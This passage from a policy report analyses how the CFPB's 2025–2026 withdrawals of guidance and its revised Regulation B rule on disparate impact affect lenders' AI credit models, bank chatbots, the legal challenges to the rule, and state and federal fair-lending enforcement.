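The lender can rely on the sample forms if the reasons it gives are true. For now, it can also rely on the Bureau's stated lack of interest in enforcing the withdrawn guidance, but that protection is weak because Vought promised leniency toward firms that depart from the guidance, not permission to break Regulation B. State officials and other federal agencies did not promise leniency, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves. A later director could also restore the circulars as quickly as Vought withdrew them. For these reasons, America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* advised the trade group's members to be cautious about changing their procedures.

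Borrowers' lawyers can still use the circulars' reasoning. The National Consumer Law Center advises them to adopt the analysis as their own, or to cite a circular and note that the Bureau has withdrawn it for review. It notes that courts still occasionally cite a Federal Trade Commission commentary on credit reporting that lost its official status in 2011, and that the Supreme Court cited it in 2017.

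The circulars would not have bound judges even if they had stayed in place. Until 2024, courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may consider the agency's view. The Law360 article concluded that the withdrawal was "in some ways" of limited effect because the guidance had already lost much of its value in court, while NCLC expects well-reasoned guidance to remain persuasive. Under both views, a circular is about as persuasive as its arguments, so the 2022 and 2023 circulars should still persuade courts where they quote Regulation B, but less so where they go beyond it.

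The law is less settled for existing customers. In private lawsuits, card companies have argued that someone who already has an account is no longer an "applicant" and so has no right to be told why the company cut their credit limit. The Bureau had opposed this argument in court briefs and in a 2022 advisory opinion. Vought withdrew the opinion without taking a position on the question, so customers no longer have the Bureau's support on an issue they may still have to argue in court.

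There appears to be no published court ruling since May 2025 on whether reasons derived from an AI model satisfy ECOA, and no new Bureau statement on the question. One reason may be that victims have trouble detecting such violations. The applicant in the example has a notice giving her income as the reason, and unless she earns a great deal she has little cause to doubt it. An examiner could have compared the notice with the model, but the applicant would have to sue before she could get the lender's records. Private lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for examinations, even though the legal right is intact.

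### Chatbots

The Bureau's 2023 chatbot study is not among the 67 withdrawn documents. Withdrawing it would not have changed what banks must do, since it created no duties.

The statutes behind its warnings still apply. Federal law bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance, and a bank is still responsible if it misleads customers through software. Willis noted that every state has a similar law. Not every wrong answer breaks these laws, but a bank would have trouble defending itself if it knew its chatbot regularly misstated a fee and left it running.

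Section 1034(c) of the Consumer Financial Protection Act, the part of Dodd-Frank that governs the Bureau, imposes a more specific duty. It requires large banks and credit unions to comply with a customer's request for information in "a timely manner". Vought withdrew the 2023 opinion on this section but quoted the duty in his footnote. Even without the opinion, a customer who asks a chatbot for her account records and still can't get them after weeks of trying has a good argument that the bank has not complied.

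Chatbots can also trigger the duty to explain a refusal. Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender that evaluates a consumer's information and tells her it would not approve a loan has denied an application, even if she only asked whether she might qualify. The commentary gives the example of a mortgage lender that mentions a past bankruptcy. The same reasoning should apply to a chatbot that collects someone's financial details and replies that she would not be approved. The lender would then owe her an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. A bank that regards its chatbot as customer service could easily miss this duty.

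Evidence about chatbot failures, which the Bureau's study took largely from complaints, is becoming harder to get. The 67 documents included three policy statements on publishing complaints, and NCLC asked in May 2025 whether the database would disappear. In August 2026 the Bureau announced that it would stop publishing complaint narratives, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. The law still requires it to collect complaints, but outsiders will no longer be able to read new accounts of "doom loops" in the database.

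### No replacement from the Bureau

By early December 2026 the Bureau had apparently issued no new guidance on AI in credit decisions or customer service, though it had issued guidance on other subjects. PYMNTS's *CFPB Advises Lenders to Consider Applicants’ Immigration Status* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Bureau reminded creditors that they must consider immigration status when they assess whether someone can repay a loan. It is hard to see how that reduces compliance burdens, which was Vought's test for new guidance. The same month, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*, it withdrew a 2020 advisory on credit programs for underserved communities, calling it "now outdated" because of the Bureau's own recent fair lending changes. The Bureau has never given a specific reason like this for withdrawing the AI circulars.

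Other regulators have filled part of the gap. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state bank regulators published the questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when reviewing a bank's AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued its own guide for examiners. According to *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), the guide adds no new rules but shows banks what examiners will ask.

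Vought named the OCC as one of the agencies whose work the Bureau's enforcement duplicated, in his view. There is dispute over whether OCC examiners will ask about reasons for refusing credit. The advocacy group Better Markets complained that the OCC's AI guide for banks ignores the fair lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

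## Whether biased lending models can still be challenged

A lender can give every applicant an accurate reason for refusal and still use a model that refuses far more Black applicants than white ones. Until July 21, 2026, Regulation B treated such a gap as possible discrimination even if it was unintentional. The Bureau removed that part of the regulation, and civil rights groups are asking two federal courts to restore it.

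Intent is hard to prove when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Such a model can disadvantage a group simply because the data that predict repayment, such as shopping habits or addresses, differ between groups. A hypothetical card lender's model never receives an applicant's race, but approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Another version predicts defaults just as well and approves 69% and 60% respectively. Under the effects test, a borrower would point to the 20-percentage-point gap. The lender would answer that it needs to predict defaults. The borrower would reply that the other version does so equally well with a nine-point gap, and the lender would probably lose.

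Showing that a fairer version of the model exists does little to help a borrower who has to prove intent. Software picked its inputs because they improved accuracy, and there may be no email in which anyone said they wanted to turn down Black applicants.

### What the Bureau deleted

The CFPB made the change in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22. The rule followed an April 2025 executive order that set a federal policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

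Regulation B used to say that Congress intended the effects test to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. It now says that ECOA does not provide for that test. The Bureau also deleted the explanation of the test from the Official Interpretations.

The CFPB also removed a warning from its commentary on credit scoring systems that borrowers could use the effects test to challenge neutral factors in those systems. It kept a remark that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid disparate treatment. That remark is reasonable for a simple scorecard with a dozen known factors, but less so for a model with a thousand inputs, some of which may stand in for race. Lenders can now quote it without the warning that used to follow.

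A lender still may not use race, sex or any other protected characteristic except age as a variable in a scoring system, and it may not count old age against an applicant. Neutral criteria are still illegal if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. For example, a lender that picked postal codes to avoid Black neighborhoods would break the law.

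The Bureau's January 2025 findings describe a harder case, in which auto lenders knowingly kept variables that predicted protected characteristics. A lender can know this about a variable without intending to discriminate. A borrower could offer the lender's own analysis as evidence of intent, and the lender would reply that it kept the variable to predict defaults. When commenters on the rule asked what evidence would be enough to prove discrimination, the Bureau left the question to judges.

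The CFPB discusses AI only briefly. Opponents had argued that disparate impact matters most for automated models, where intent is hardest to prove. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability may burden AI developers and lenders, and so hold back models that could expand access to credit. It added that if ECOA leaves some harmful but neutral practices legal, Congress made that choice.

Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking an applicant's race, so they estimate it from data such as surnames and addresses when they test a model for bias. Several commenters also asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders could keep doing this. The Bureau declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

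The refusal leaves a lender that wants to fix a biased model in an awkward position. The Bureau argues that disparate impact liability pushes lenders to treat people differently by race to even out results. Choosing the fairer model in the example would not obviously do that, because the same formula would still score everyone. But the lender would have chosen the formula partly for its effect on Black applicants, and the new wording on proxies covers an intention to advantage or disadvantage a group. Nothing in the rule forbids the choice, but a cautious lender might prefer not to look for the fairer model at all.

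The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. It barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow.

### What ECOA's wording supports

ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other protected characteristics. The Bureau reads those words as referring to a lender's reasons for acting, not the results. It contrasts ECOA with two statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims, both of which contain language about effects that ECOA lacks. The employment discrimination law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. In *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 case on the Fair Housing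 Act, the Court said such language was of "central importance".

An earlier case on age discrimination at work, *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), also helps the Bureau. Four justices found that a provision with wording about effects allowed disparate impact claims. They noted that a neighboring provision of the same statute, a plain ban on discrimination much like ECOA's, did not allow them.

Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act is harder for the Bureau to explain. It forbids discrimination "because of" race in home loans and similar transactions. It does not mention effects either, but the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau answers that the Court explained this only briefly and relied partly on the section's exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination. None of ECOA's exemptions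 works that way. But the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it first passed section 805, so the exemption is weaker evidence of what the original ban meant.

Opponents also cite the text of ECOA, which requires a court setting punitive damages to consider how far the lender's "failure of compliance was intentional". This implies that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replies that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. A simpler answer is that ECOA also requires notices, which a lender can easily fail to send by accident, so the phrase makes sense even if ECOA does not cover disparate impact.

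The opponents' best evidence is from 1976, when Congress added race to ECOA. The Senate committee wrote in its report that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" as well as the motives, and it named *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, as a guide. A House report supported the same view. Relying on these reports, the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, adopted the effects test in January 1977.

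The Bureau replies that both houses voted on the statute, not on the 1976 committee reports, and that the Supreme Court has never recognized disparate impact claims on the basis of such reports alone. Supporters of the new rule make a weaker objection, that the ban on discrimination dates from 1974, two years before the reports, but Congress reenacted all of ECOA in 1976.

In its complaint in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance describes the rule as contrary to fifty years of consistent congressional, regulatory and judicial authority. That is a fair description of the regulators' record, but there is less support from the appeals courts. By the Bureau's count, two have held that ECOA covers disparate impact and two have assumed it without deciding, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of the two holdings on other grounds. By contrast, when Congress amended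 the Fair Housing Act in 1988, all nine appeals courts that had considered the question agreed that the Act covered disparate impact.

The opponents therefore have better evidence of what Congress expected in 1976, but the Bureau has the better argument from the statute's text, to which the current Supreme Court usually gives more weight.

### Costs and savings

The Bureau also defends the rule as a relief to lenders. It expects them to spend less on testing and auditing their models, documenting the business need for their policies and evaluating alternatives. Examiners had told card lenders to do much the same work.

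The CFPB gives no figure for these savings. It estimates that lenders will each face a one-time cost of at most $5,600 to $9,600 to adjust to the change. It accepts that some borrowers "may be more likely to be denied credit or to pay higher prices", but it does not estimate how many. One commenter suggested using the Bureau's examination and enforcement records. The Bureau refused, partly because settlements cover an unknown share of possible cases and lenders may not have agreed with examiners' findings. Those are good reasons not to treat the records as a full count, but the records could still have shown what kinds of harm had been found under the old rule.

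The Bureau says any harm to borrowers may be small because lenders must still obey the Fair Housing Act and state laws. A consumer group objected that if those laws keep lenders from changing their behavior, lenders will not save much either. The Bureau replied that savings are possible but not certain, and that lenders may spend less on examinations in any case. The objection still applies to mortgage lenders, who have to keep testing for disparate impact. Credit card and car lenders could save more, at greater risk to their customers.

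### The two lawsuits

Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued in Washington on May 27, 2026, together with two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The companies help lenders detect and reduce bias in credit models, including machine-learning models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The companies expect to lose business, which gives them a commercial motive but may also help the plaintiffs show the concrete injury that federal courts require.

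The old Regulation B did not expressly require lenders to test their AI algorithms for accidental bias, so National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* overstated the change when it reported that banks would no longer have a legal duty to do so. Under the old rule, though, a lender that skipped such tests risked liability if its model was biased. Mortgage lenders still run that risk under the Fair Housing Act.

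The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, exceeds the Bureau's powers and resulted from a flawed process. They also argue that it is invalid because of how the acting director got his post, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The court could therefore strike down the rule without deciding whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. Judge Beryl Howell will decide the case mainly on the Bureau's rulemaking record, without a trial. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. It predicts that the loser will appeal and that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau. Such a ruling would hurt the plaintiffs' cause more than the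 rule does, because a later director can rewrite a regulation, but only Congress could reverse the Supreme Court's reading of ECOA.

The National Urban League (a civil rights organization) and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. The Legal Defense Fund and NCLC represent them. This suit, too, challenges all three of the rule's changes. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), NCLC's Odette Williamson says that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products". Appeals in this case and the Washington case would go to different courts, and the court for this one is not among the four whose decisions the Bureau discusses. The two cases could therefore produce conflicting rulings, which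 would make Supreme Court review more likely.

### Other federal enforcers

Other federal agencies have adopted the Bureau's position. On June 12, 2026, the Justice Department advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) that ECOA creates no disparate impact liability. The department reasoned, much as the Bureau did, that the statute's wording concerns a lender's state of mind and that other evidence of the statute's purpose cannot override that wording. Judges do not have to follow the opinion.

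The FTC, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, announced on August 7 that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims. It will also stop bringing "unfair discrimination" claims under its general consumer protection law, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). It will still pursue intentional discrimination. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the FTC also changed the compliance duties in three Biden-era settlements.

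Under the old Regulation B, a difference in effect between groups was not enough to make a practice illegal, because a lender could defend the practice as a business need. In announcing the policy, the FTC nonetheless argued that disparate impact has no apparent limits, since "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently".

The advocacy group Free Press argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that ECOA does allow the commission to bring these claims. The FTC had only two members, both Republicans, at the time of the decision, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). A future commission could reverse the policy by a vote. The Bureau's change is a regulation, so it will take longer to undo unless a court strikes it down.

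### Mortgages, private suits and state law

The rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state law (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Because those laws still apply, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) warns against overstating the rule's practical effect, though it welcomes the rule as a "meaningful course correction".

That advice is sound for mortgages. The Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, the Bureau cannot change that, and borrowers can sue on their own. But federal enforcement is weaker than it was. According to Good Morning America's *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing federal rule*, the National Fair Housing Alliance claims that the administration has halved the staff of the housing department's fair housing office and proposed ending a grant program for nonprofits that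 work on housing discrimination.

The Fair Housing Act does not cover credit cards, ordinary car loans or most student loans. It would not have applied to the problems with credit models that the Bureau's examiners reported in January 2025, because those involved card and auto lenders.

Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under ECOA, because judges decide what the statute means. The federal appeals court for the western states accepted such claims in 1982, and that decision still binds trial courts there. Elsewhere, a borrower may have to persuade the court that ECOA's wording allows these claims before it will examine the model. ECOA also protects lenders that follow an official Bureau regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. A lender sued over decisions made since July 21, 2026 will probably rely on that protection.

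Borrowers also have difficulty getting evidence, because one refusal does not show that a model harms a group. A borrower needs results for thousands of applicants, estimates of their race and usually an expert who can test other versions of the model. The Bureau's examiners could get the data without suing, but its planned layoffs would fall heavily on them.

State law matters most for credit cards, car loans and student loans. Some state laws resemble ECOA and recognize disparate impact. A state attorney general also has money and investigators that a single borrower lacks. A lender that uses one model nationwide may meet the strictest state's standard everywhere. One commenter told the Bureau that banks were unlikely to change their fair lending programs much because states and private parties could still sue them.

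State-law protection depends on where the borrower lives. State attorneys general told the Bureau that they had relied on strong federal enforcement. A state law copied from ECOA may also lose its value if the state's courts follow federal courts in interpreting the same words.

States have less power over national banks, which include many of the largest card issuers. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), which began with New York's inquiry into possible racial discrimination in mortgage lending, the Supreme Court ruled that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce the state's fair lending law but may not subpoena the bank's records before suing. A state that suspects a national bank's credit model is biased therefore needs enough evidence to sue before it can make the bank hand over the model.
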